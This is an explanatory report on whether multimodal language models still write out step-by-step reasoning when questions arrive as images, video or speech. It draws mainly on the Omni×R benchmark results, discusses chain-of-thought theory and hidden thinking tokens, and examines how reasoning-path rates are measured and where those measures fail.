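# Whether multimodal models still reason step by step when the input is an image, video or audio

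## The question and the background it needs

Multimodal language models are AI systems that take in text and pictures, and sometimes video and sound, and reply in text. Many solve a written problem by writing out the steps before they answer. When the same problem is given as a picture, a video or speech, some skip the steps and give only the answer. Since 2024, researchers have measured how often this happens and how it affects accuracy.

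*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's replies to the same problem given as text and as an image. Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks the first 4 miles in an hour and the next 2 miles in another hour, and she wants to average 4 miles an hour over the whole trail. How fast must she walk the rest? The model was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Given the problem as text, it wrote 593 characters of working. It reasoned that Marissa has covered 6 miles in 2 hours and that 12 miles at 4 miles an hour takes 3 hours, so she has 1 hour left for 6 miles. It correctly answered 6. Given an image of the same words, it wrote only 19 characters, consisting of the wrong answer, 12, and the tags that the prompt told it to put around its answer.

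Twelve is wrong. It is also the length of the trail, so the model may have copied it from the question, or it may have attempted the sum and made a mistake. The nineteen-character response is too short to show which. Sun and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### Chain of thought

The working in the text reply is called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the term for intermediate steps, written in ordinary language, that lead to the final answer. They placed eight worked examples before each question for the model to imitate. One question was how many apples a cafeteria had after it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote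 that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

The gain depended heavily on the problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each (the hiking problem is one), accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that take a single operation, the gain was tiny or negative. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

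Writing out intermediate steps can help because of how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To produce each token, it passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. It then adds the token to its input and runs the whole stack again, so once it has written "3 hours", it can subtract from that figure in the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* describes this in terms of memory, with the model able to use each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state".

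Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. After reading tokens x₁ to xₙ, a model outputs the token TF(x₁, …, xₙ). With *i* steps of chain of thought, its answer is TF(x₁, …, xₙ₊ᵢ), where xₙ₊₁ to xₙ₊ᵢ are its own earlier outputs. Without those steps, the model's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence. With *T* steps, the limit rises to *T*. They proved that, without chain of thought, a model of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. With *T* steps, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, the same model can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of *T* gates can. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the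 input length, the model is still limited to AC⁰.

They also trained small models on four artificial tasks. Modular addition splits easily into parallel parts, and shallow models can learn it without a chain of thought. The other three tasks, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, seem to need their operations done in order. Models without a chain of thought either needed many layers to learn these tasks or failed.

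None of this proves that Qwen3-VL-8B had to write out steps to solve the hiking problem. The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow long, and the hiking problem needs only a few sums, which a model with many layers might do in one pass. Some designs also add rounds of computation without adding words, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls these latent thought. A model that writes only an answer may therefore still have computed intermediate steps.

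Two controls from Wei and colleagues narrow down what the written steps contribute. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, then the answer. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy in both cases was about the same as with no reasoning. So extra tokens alone were not enough, and neither was spelling out the topic somewhere in the reply. The steps had to come before the answer, where the model could still use them. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it carries no result to the next step.

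### How pictures, video and sound reach the language model

In every case, a language model writes the answer, but the question reaches it differently depending on the type of input. The system splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. For an image, a separate network called an encoder produces the vectors. In the six open-weight models that Sun and colleagues tested, the language model processes these vectors, called "visual tokens", in the same stream as any text. Qwen3-VL-8B needed about 2.8 times as much computation to take in a GSM8K question as an image than as text.

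The model receives video as a series of still images, so it doesn't receive anything that appears only between them. *Omni×R* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sampled one frame per second and dropped any frames beyond 250, the most images that the interface to OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted.

Multimodal models usually process sound in a similar way. Software splits the recording into very short segments and measures the energy at each pitch in each segment, and an audio encoder turns these measurements into vectors. In some voice assistants, a speech recogniser instead transcribes the recording first, so the language model receives only text, which may contain transcription errors.

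So when a question arrives in another input modality (form of input), errors can arise at two points. The encoder may lose information, such as a digit. Or the encoder may preserve everything, but the language model may still respond differently to visual or audio tokens than to text. The hiking replies look like the second problem, though the example alone cannot rule out a misread digit.

### Requested and unrequested reasoning

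*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) found that models could reason step by step without worked examples in the prompt. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on arithmetic, symbolic and logical problems. This report uses "requested reasoning" to mean reasoning that a model writes after such an instruction.

The hiking prompt contained no such instruction. It told the model to put only the final answer inside tags, and neither requested nor prohibited reasoning outside them. The model wrote the 593 characters of reasoning without being asked. Current models write a lot of unrequested reasoning, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the likely reason: developers train them on data full of step-by-step solutions.

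Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how strongly 29 open-weight models tend to reason step by step, using only text questions. When the prompt did not mention showing work, every reply to a GSM8K question ran past 16 tokens. When the prompt forbade showing work "under any circumstances", a third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens. Because length is only a rough sign of reasoning, they also had a language model read a sample of replies to a milder prompt that asked for just the answer. On GSM8K, it found a real reasoning step in 63% of the long replies and at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

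For typed arithmetic, we should expect models to write out steps unless the prompt discourages them, and sometimes even then, so the bare reply to the hiking image is odd. Because the prompt affects whether models write steps, experiments with different prompts measure different things. Sun and colleagues mostly observed what models do when nobody asks for steps. Chen and colleagues told every model, in text, to think step by step. Gemini 1.5 Flash still skipped the steps on most video questions, so it failed to follow an instruction as well as leaving out its chain of thought. Small changes in wording matter too. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence that asks for the final answer, the share of long replies changed.

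### Visible working and thinking tokens

The working discussed so far appears in the reply, where anyone can read it. Many newer models also reason in a separate stage before the reply begins. The tokens they generate in this stage are called thinking tokens, or "reasoning tokens" in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Ariel and colleagues note that in the newest flagship models from three leading developers, this stage runs by default and users can no longer turn it off completely.

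Outsiders see little of this stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the thinking text they receive is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of its models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI supplies the raw text for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it has released, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models it hosts itself do not offer this for now.

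A short reply from such a model is poor evidence of how much it reasoned, because it may have generated two thousand thinking tokens first, or none. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, describes a mode in which Claude decides for each request when to think and how much. A model with that freedom could think less about a photographed problem than about a typed one, and the difference would not show in the visible reply.

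### Three claims that are easy to run together

The hiking example suggests three claims, and each needs its own evidence: the model skipped the steps, skipping them caused the wrong answer, and the model should have written them out.

A formula from the survey by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, helps to keep them apart. Let *P* be the prompt, *Q* the question, *R* the written working and *A* the answer. Then

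*p*(*A*, *R* | *P*, *Q*) = *p*(*R* | *P*, *Q*) × *p*(*A* | *P*, *Q*, *R*).

The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its working, *R*, times the probability of its answer, *A*, given that working. Presenting *Q* as a picture instead of text can change either factor. It can make the model more likely to leave *R* empty or, if the model misreads the question, more likely to give a wrong *A* whatever *R* contains.

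The claim that a model writes no steps is only about *R*. Researchers can check it by reading outputs, without knowing the right answers, if they have a sound rule for what counts as a step and no hidden thinking stage came before the output.

Showing that the missing steps cause the errors is much harder. In the hiking pair, the form of the input and the presence of working both changed, so we can't tell which of them produced the 12. Models can also answer correctly without writing out steps. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged under four words per image reply and got 91% right, about the same as with text. Sun and colleagues argue that missing steps are the main cause of the modality gap, meaning accuracy on text minus accuracy on the same questions in another form, but they describe their evidence as correlational and intervention-based, not fully causal.

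Whether steps would have helped is another separate question. If a model skips steps and does badly on both text and image inputs, writing steps might raise both scores, but their absence doesn't explain why one score is lower than the other. If the model misreads the 12-mile trail as a 72-mile trail, it could write flawless steps and still get the wrong speed.

The measured benefit of step-by-step prompting also depends on what researchers compare it with. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Step-by-step prompting gained 2.7 points over replies where they asked the model for only the answer, and 16.0 points over replies that they began for the model and cut off after 16 tokens. Most of the difference between these gains arose because the model often wrote out steps even when asked for only the answer. On HotpotQA,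 whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain across the 29 open-weight models was only 0.7 points, so even in text, reasoning in steps sometimes hardly helps.

### Why researchers study it

The obvious reason to ask whether models still reason step by step is accuracy. People photograph worksheets and ask questions aloud. If a model does worse on these than on typed questions only because it stopped writing out its reasoning, the problem may be easy to fix, but a model that cannot read the worksheet needs a different fix.

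Chen and colleagues also care about consistency. They think a model that people expect to reason should produce a reasoning path, meaning visible working rather than a bare answer, in every input modality. This matters in practice because, if the form of the input changes how a model answers, a developer who has tested it on typed questions has learned little about how it behaves on photographs. Uniform behaviour would matter less, though, if direct answers to pictures turned out to be just as accurate.

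The remaining reason is that people can inspect only the reasoning that a model has written down. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour. They read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions from LaMDA, a Google model, and found that 46% were almost right apart from a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step, while the other 54% had misunderstood the problem or become incoherent. Among 50 solutions with correct answers, two had reached them by luck. They could not have sorted the solutions this way from the answers alone, though they noted that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. With the hiking image, there is no written working to show how the model reached 12.

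## The same questions in text, image, video and audio: the Omni×R experiment

Omni×R is a set of test questions that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Every question exists as text, an image, a video and speech. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on these paired inputs and counted how often each model wrote out its steps, which they say no benchmark had measured before. According to their contributions note, the idea came from Gemini Flash models' inconsistent reasoning about images.

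All seven models date from 2024. Google's *Model versions* lists May 2025 as the retirement date for both Gemini models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists dates between July 2025 and April 2026 for the three Claude 3 models, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini in January 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot easily rerun most of the experiment, and its results may not hold for current models. One advantage of these older models is that none had a separate thinking stage, so any reasoning a model put into words appeared in its reply.

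### One question in four forms

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, from physics to law. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed the exam to require reasoning and to make guessing ineffective. Most questions have ten options, so a model that guesses gets about 11% right. Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each subject, 1,400 in all.

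Chen and colleagues first tried GSM8K and ARC, but Gemini 1.5 Pro got 99.1% of the GSM8K problems right as text, so they suspected it had seen them in training. A model that remembers a problem might need only a few words of a recording to answer it. MMLU-Pro came out after the Gemini models, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because its law, history, philosophy and health questions all come from an older exam, MMLU, with extra wrong options added.

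For the images, software drew each question in black on a white background. It replaced symbols that the font lacked, such as π, with their codes in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For the speech, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote any equations in words ("x squared minus five x"), and Google's text-to-speech system read the result aloud, which took 32 seconds on average. The videos show one word at a time, each for one second. The average video has 117 frames and lasts about two minutes, and the longest has 552 frames. Chen and colleagues chose these plain renderings because a program that generates pictures or films might leave out something the model needs. They expected models to do as well on the images as on the text.

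Only the Gemini models accepted audio, and Claude's interface took at most five images at the time, too few for video. GPT-4o's interface had a 250-image limit, which cut off the ends of the longest videos, where the answer options appear.

The main experiment always gave the instruction as typed text, even when the question was in an image, video or audio clip. The instruction told the model to think step by step and to finish with "The answer is (X)". Omni×R therefore measures reasoning that models were asked to do.

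Chen and colleagues print Gemini 1.5 Flash's four replies to a question about the average and marginal cost of producing 10 cameras, when the total cost of x cameras is C(x) = 2 + x³. The total for 10 cameras is $1,002, so the average cost is $100.20. The marginal cost is the derivative, 3x², which is $300 when x is 10.

- **Text:** Flash worked out the average, never calculated the marginal cost, and picked the right option, J.
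- **Image:** It calculated both costs correctly and then picked E, which is wrong.
- **Speech:** It wrote out steps but made two mistakes. It divided 1,002 by 10 and got 102, and it gave the derivative as 3(2 + x)², which belongs to (2 + x)³. If the voice said "two plus x cubed", the words fit either formula.
- **Video:** It replied "The answer is C", with no working, and was wrong.

According to the caption, neither the video reply nor the speech reply contains reasoning, but the speech reply clearly does. The reply with the best reasoning of the four gave a wrong answer, perhaps because Flash matched its result to the wrong letter.

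### How often the models wrote out steps

Chen and colleagues wrote a search pattern to count the replies with reasoning. An output counts as having no reasoning path if it "starts with 'the answer/response is (*.)'" and has fewer than 40 words. Every other output counts as having a reasoning path, including any bare answer that opens differently. The table gives the reasoning-path rate, which is the percentage of outputs counted as having one.

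| Model | Text | Audio | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.9 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.1 | 82.3 | 54.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.6 | – | 72.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 100 | – | 100 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | – | 100 | 95.7 |

Flash wrote steps for about half of the images and fewer than a quarter of the videos. Haiku wrote them for roughly three in four images. The other five models wrote steps for more than 90% of questions in every format they could take in, so even in 2024 most of these models usually followed the instruction to reason.

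### Whether smaller models skip steps more

Chen and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to write reasoning paths less often for images, video and audio. The developers have not published these models' sizes, but each company sells a range: Gemini Pro and Flash; Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; GPT-4o and 4o-mini. Within each range, the smallest model never wrote reasoning paths more often than a larger one, but the gaps varied widely. On video, Flash was 67.9 points behind Pro, while 4o-mini was 3.4 points behind GPT-4o. On images, Haiku was 27.2 points behind both Opus and Sonnet, while 4o-mini was level with GPT-4o.

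The pattern doesn't hold across companies, since GPT-4o-mini wrote steps more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro on both images and video. With three small models, one of which hardly ever skips steps, we can't separate the effect of size from that of how each company trained its models. Including Flash also biases the sample, because its behaviour prompted the study. Flash skipped steps in about one in nine text replies, so some of its low rates may reflect a general tendency to answer briefly.

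A later result also suggests that larger models don't always handle image input better. Sun and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on GSM8K, with the instruction as text and the problem as an image. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 95.1% on pure text to 4.5%, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 20%. These are accuracy figures, not reasoning-path rates, and the smaller model's score had much less room to fall.

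### Which form of input suppresses reasoning most

Chen and colleagues also report that replies to audio most resemble replies to text, and that video has the lowest rate of reasoning paths. Video did come last in all four models that accepted it, but the drop was large only for Flash. For GPT-4o, last place amounts to about 13 bare answers in 1,400, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates for images and video are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

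There is less evidence for the claim about audio, because only two models were tested on audio. Pro's rates for audio and images differ by 0.8 points, or about 11 replies, which is too little to rank them. The claim that speech preserves reasoning better than images do therefore rests only on Flash's results.

Whether accuracy was higher with audio or images also depended on the question set. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.1% with speech and 79.5% with images on ARC, but 86.8% with speech and 92.5% with images on GSM8K. Video was worst for both Gemini models on both sets, but the videos all showed one word at a time. The models might respond very differently to a film of a teacher at a whiteboard.

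### Reasoning paths and accuracy

Models that still wrote out their steps did not keep most of their accuracy, so missing steps probably did not cause most of the errors.

| Model | Text | Audio | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 | 56.6 | 57.3 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.9 | 53.9 | 36.3 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.7 | – | 26.9 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.4 | – | 18.8 | – |
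| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.5 | – | 9.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | – | 60.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6 | – | 48.5 | 18.6 |

Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet wrote out reasoning steps for every image, but Opus answered 26.9% correctly and Sonnet 18.8%. GPT-4o-mini wrote them out for 95.7% of the videos, but its accuracy on video was 18.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 41.2 points lower on video than on text, although it reasoned step by step in more than 90% of its replies. Flash skipped the steps on almost half of the images and still scored higher on images than all three Claude models.

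Flash's accuracy and reasoning-path rate both fall from text to audio to images to video. This is consistent with skipped steps causing wrong answers, but inputs that are hard to read could lower both. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for Flash's replies with and without a path. Even that comparison might not separate the two explanations, because Flash may skip steps mostly on the questions it finds hardest to read.

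Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy Flash loses when it stops reasoning. They gave five models MMLU-Pro questions as text, both with step-by-step reasoning and with direct answers. GPT-4o gained the most from reasoning, 19.1 points, scoring 72.6% with it and 53.5% without. Suppose Flash also loses 19.1 points on the questions where it stops reasoning. Its reasoning-path rate is 65.7 points lower on video than on text, so the expected loss is 0.657 × 19.1, or about 12.5 points, compared with an actual loss of 54.8. For images, the same calculation gives an expected loss of about 6.6 points, compared with an actual loss of 33.6.

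The estimate takes its key number from another model, so it is only a guide to scale. But Flash's 15.1% on video, which is close to guessing, is hard to explain by direct answering alone. Gemma-7B, the weakest of the five models Wang and colleagues tested, got 27.0% right when it answered text questions directly. If Flash had read the video properly and only skipped the working, it should have scored well above 15.1%.

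The sizes of the gaps should also be treated with caution, because several of the text scores look high. Wang and colleagues measured Claude 3 Sonnet at 56.8% on MMLU-Pro, 20.6 points below the Omni×R figure. Omni×R weights the 14 subjects equally, but this can't account for the difference. Sonnet averaged about 52% on the six subjects for which Wang and colleagues print a score, so it would have needed about 96% on the other eight to reach the Omni×R figure. The two text scores for GPT-4o agree to within about a point. The teams used different prompts and answer extraction methods, and neither team explains the discrepancy for Sonnet. With 56.8% as the baseline, Sonnet's modality gap on images would be 38 points instead of 58.6. Chen and colleagues also print two different text scores for Haiku, 72.5% and 76.5%.

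### How much misreading explains

Another printed example shows that a model can write out steps and still answer wrongly. The question asks for 4¾% of $24.85, which is $1.18. Given text, GPT-4o converted 4¾% to 0.0475, multiplied and chose the right option. Given the video, it calculated 4/3 of $24.85 and answered $33.13, which was not one of the options. Given the image, it calculated ¾ of $24.85, got $18.64 and concluded that the answer was not on the list. Both wrong replies count as containing a reasoning path, and their arithmetic is sound, but GPT-4o had misread the question.

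To measure misreading, Chen and colleagues had each model transcribe the images and calculated its character error rate:

CER = (S + I + D) / N

Here S is the number of characters the model replaced, I is the number it inserted, D is the number it left out, and N is the number of characters in the original text. A rate of 0.10 means one error for every ten characters.

They also changed the layout. The original images ran all the options together in one paragraph, as in "A. gene flow. B. temporal isolation. C. disruptive selection." The clearer images set the options apart and aligned their letters. The models then answered the questions again, with the same step-by-step instruction.

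| Model | CER, original layout | CER, clearer layout | Accuracy (%), original layout | Accuracy (%), clearer layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.03 | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.19 | 0.05 | 26.9 | 33.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.18 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.34 | 0.26 | 9.9 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.11 | 60.1 | 65.5 |
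| GPT-4o-mini | 0.12 | 0.11 | 48.5 | 52.1 |

Every model scored higher with the clearer layout, by 3.6 to 10.1 points. The wording of the questions had not changed, so at least that much of the original drop came from how the images looked. The three Claude models made the most transcription errors on the original images and had the three lowest scores, which also suggests that trouble reading the images lowers scores.

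Yet the error rates leave a lot unexplained. In the clearer layout, Opus got only about one character in twenty wrong, but it answered just 33.5% of the questions correctly, against 77.7% as text. With the same images, it scored 62.6% when it transcribed each one first and then answered from its own transcript. So Opus could read most of the words, and it wrote out reasoning steps, but it did badly when it had to do both in one reply. GPT-4o gained 5.4 points from the clearer layout, though its character error rate stayed at 0.11.

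Character error rate is a crude measure of misreading because it counts a lost comma the same as a lost 4 in 4¾%. Sun and colleagues later found that the error rate of a model's transcript was only weakly correlated with whether the model answered correctly from that transcript (0.163 across models and tasks). They suggest that a few crucial symbols may matter more than overall reading accuracy.

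Comparing Flash with GPT-4o-mini in the same figures gives the best hint in Omni×R that skipping steps does some harm. The two models had similar scores on text, 69.9% and 72.6%, and similar transcription error rates on the original images. But Flash lost 33.6 points between text and images, while 4o-mini lost 24.1. Flash wrote steps for 54.3% of those images and 4o-mini for all of them. Flash's extra loss of 9.5 points is not far from the rough estimate above of 6.6 points for its missing steps. On the images with the clearer layout, Flash transcribed much more accurately than 4o-mini but still scored 8.5 points lower. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can only suggest a cause.

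Chen and colleagues also tested videos with two, four or eight words on each frame instead of one. Flash's accuracy rose from 15.1% with one word per frame to 17.5%, 23.9% and 27.1%. Pro's rose from 36.3% to 42.1%, 46.3% and 47.9%. Cutting the question into single words therefore accounts for about 12 points of each model's loss. At eight words per frame, both models were still more than nine points below their scores on the original images. Chen and colleagues think more context in each frame helps the models understand the video. They do not give reasoning-path rates for these versions, so we don't know whether Flash also began to write steps more often.

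Spoken options helped as well. When the question came as a video and the options as speech, Pro scored 40.1% and Flash 25.9%. These scores are sharply lower than those for text, as Chen and colleagues point out, but they are 3.8 and 10.8 points higher than the scores for video alone. Combining an image with speech also beat the image alone, by 4.5 points for Pro and 12.8 for Flash. Speech seems to have spared the models some of the difficulty of reading the options from a screen.

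For the conference version, Chen and colleagues added four models that had openly available weights or came from smaller developers, but again did not report reasoning-path rates. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.1% on text and 63.5% on images, a smaller gap than for any of the seven main models. It scored only 11.0% on video. VideoLLaMA2 scored 45.2% on text, 4.1% on images and 3.9% on video. Its image and video scores are so far below what guessing would achieve that they suggest it often failed to choose any valid option.

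### Questions from real videos

A smaller part of Omni×R uses 100 clips on mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding from educational YouTube channels. Two people spent about 30 hours each looking for clips that pose a hard question and show everything needed to solve it, but not the answer. They deliberately kept some irrelevant or misleading frames. For the image version, they picked the frame or frames that contain the question. Five people typed out the text version and turned open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones. The audio is the original soundtrack if it contains the whole question, and otherwise a synthetic voice reading the transcript.

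The percentages of correct answers are higher than on the synthetic questions in almost every case.

| Model | Text | Audio | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | 71 | 78 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80 | 64 | 65 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78 | – | 41 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 66 | – | 39 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | – | 33 | – |
| GPT-4o | 85 | – | 79 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | – | 63 | 66 |

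The losses on video are much smaller here. Flash scored 27 points lower on video than on text, compared with 54.8 points lower on the synthetic questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 9 points lower, compared with 54.0. Chen and colleagues point out that a single frame of a real clip can show the whole question, so a model that finds that frame needs little from the others. The losses were smaller even though the average clip, at about 256 frames, was longer than the GPT models' interface allowed. On images, the Claude models again had the largest losses, between 27 and 37 points.

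With 100 questions, each one is worth a full percentage point, so differences of a few points between models or forms of input mean little. The large changes on video are less likely to be due to chance, and they suggest that showing one word per frame makes these models look worse at handling video than they are in ordinary use.

The synthetic questions may also exaggerate how often models skip steps, but Chen and colleagues published reasoning-path rates only for those questions, not for the YouTube clips. Flash's rate of 23.4% therefore describes its replies to two-minute sequences of single words.

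## How output patterns are used to detect reasoning, and where they fail

The search pattern behind the Omni×R reasoning-path rates does not detect reasoning directly. Other researchers count words or thinking tokens, search for the markers that some models put around their thinking, or have a person or another model read the outputs. These methods can give different results for the same reply, and a higher word count for images can be mistaken for more reasoning when the model was only copying out the question.

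### An opening phrase and a word limit

Chen and colleagues classed a response as skipping the working if it opened with a phrase such as "the answer is" and had fewer than 40 words. This rule suits their prompt, which asked for that phrase at the end, so a model that opens with it has skipped the working.

The following question and the replies in the table are invented to show where the rule goes wrong. A shop sells pens in packs of 6 at $4 a pack, and the model must say what 30 pens cost. The options are (A) $5, (B) $20, (C) $24 and (D) $120, and the correct answer is B. The last two columns give the verdict when a reply must meet both conditions to count as having no path ("and"), and when meeting either is enough ("or").

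| Invented reply | Words | Working? | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare answer:** The answer is (B). | 4 | No | No path | No path |
| **Brief calculation:** 30 ÷ 6 = 5 packs. 5 × $4 = $20. The answer is (B). | 15 | Yes | Path | No path (wrong) |
| **Answer, then reasons:** The answer is (B), because 30 pens make 5 packs and 5 packs cost $20. | 15 | Yes, after the answer | No path (wrong) | No path (wrong) |
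| **Restatement:** The question is about a shop that sells pens in packs of six. Each of these packs has a price of four dollars. A customer would like to buy thirty pens, and we need to find the total cost of all of them. The answer is (B). | 47 | No | Path (wrong) | Path (wrong) |
| **Transcript:** A shop sells pens in packs of 6. Each pack costs $4. How much do 30 pens cost? (A) $5 (B) $20 (C) $24 (D) $120. The answer is (B). | 30 | No | Path (wrong) | No path |
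| **Refusal:** I'm sorry, but I can't read the text in this video. | 11 | No | Path (wrong) | No path |

Chen and colleagues' wording most naturally means "and". Read that way, the rule counts the restatement, the transcript and the refusal as reasoning only because they open with other words.

Whether the rule is wrong about the reply that gives its answer before its reasons depends on how reasoning is defined. The table marks the verdict as wrong because the reply contains visible working. But the model had already chosen B when it wrote the reasons, and Wei and colleagues found that models did about as well with reasoning written after the answer as with no reasoning. A researcher who wants to know whether the working could have helped the model answer should count it as absent.

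Switching to "or" correctly moves the transcript and the refusal into the no-path group, but wrongly moves the brief calculation there too. Two of the six replies contain working, while the "and" rule finds a path in four and the "or" rule in one. The "or" rule can never give a higher path rate than the "and" rule, because it only adds outputs to the no-path group. Both rules would wrongly find a path in a longer transcript, and a copied MMLU-Pro question with ten options could easily exceed 40 words.

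Most mistakes made by the "and" rule make reasoning look more common than it is. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 23.4% on video is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and its fall from 89.1% on text is probably real. The perfect scores are less reliable. Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet's 100% on images means only that none of their outputs was both short and opened with the phrase. Some outputs could have been transcripts ending in a guess, or statements that the image was unreadable. Similar failures did occur elsewhere in the experiment. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT models to transcribe the videos, the models could not extract the text in over 46.8% of the samples.

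The Omni×R rule also depends on the prompt. Sun and colleagues asked for the answer inside tags, so the bare reply to the hiking image begins with a tag, and the rule would count that 19-character reply as a reasoning path.

### Length

Counting characters, words or tokens requires no assumptions about phrasing. In *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*, Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025) sorted training questions by the length of a model's replies. The model answered each question several times, eight by default, and they labelled the question "fast" if the replies averaged under 100 tokens and "slow" if over 200.

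Reply length depends on the kind of question. Four models wrote long replies to mathematics problems, medium ones to questions about charts or counting, and short ones when they only had to recognise something or read text in a picture. A study that compared typed mathematics with photographs of street signs would therefore find shorter replies to the images even if the form of the input made no difference.

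A short reply can still contain a reasoning step. One question showed 4 dots in 2 equal groups and asked how many were in each group. The model that Lin and colleagues trained wrote "Divide the total number of dots by the number of groups" and answered 2, using 20 tokens. A comparison model did the same division in 123 tokens. A test that counts only replies over 100 tokens as reasoning would miss the shorter one.

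Long replies can be just as misleading. The clearest real case is InternVL3-8B, a small open-weight model, on MMLU. Sun and colleagues found that its replies averaged 4.8 words when the questions were text and 122.3 words when they were images. The replies to images were about 25 times as long, but accuracy fell from 59.83% to 33.93%. The model often transcribed the image before answering, and Sun and colleagues conclude that "length alone does not measure reasoning quality". Its wrong replies to the images were also longer than its right ones, at 128.1 words against 111.0.

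The 4.8 words may also be due to a difference in instructions. In the examples that Sun and colleagues print, the text prompt for MMLU tells the model to "respond with just the letter of the correct answer", but the image contains no such instruction. If the whole test used these prompts, the text replies may be short only because the model followed that instruction.

On GSM8K, the same model wrote about as much for images as for text (142.0 words against 131.4), but its accuracy fell from 78.01% on text to 42.53% on images. Word count doesn't reveal this drop or show whether the model misread the problems, reasoned badly or used some of its words for copying.

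Researchers can compare models that write different amounts by dividing each model's average response length for text by its average for images. A ratio of 1 means equal lengths, and a high ratio suggests that the model skips steps when the input is an image. InternVL3-8B has a ratio of 0.04 on MMLU, which suggests that it skips steps for text instead. Its ratio on ARC is 5.55, but its responses there averaged only 13.1 words for text and 2.4 for images, and accuracy differed by about two points, so the high ratio is weak evidence of a severe loss of reasoning.

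A few very long failures also inflate the average reply length. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to typed GSM8K problems averaged 521.4 words, while its right answers averaged 93.9. Wrong answers made up about 6% of its replies but more than a quarter of all the words it wrote, so some of the apparent reasoning on text came from long replies that were wrong.

### Thinking markers and thinking tokens

Some models enclose their reasoning in special markers, and a program can count the replies that contain them. *Omni-AutoThink* (2025) describes a model that adjusts how much it reasons to suit each question. The paper reports accuracy and a "rate", apparently the share of replies that contain reasoning, for text alone and for text combined with sound, pictures or both.

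Counting markers does not show what is between them. A model can leave the space empty, restate the question there, or write its steps somewhere else. Labels have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues rewarded their model during training for opening with "Short Thinking:" or "Long Thinking:", so the word "thinking" in its output is not evidence of a reasoning step.

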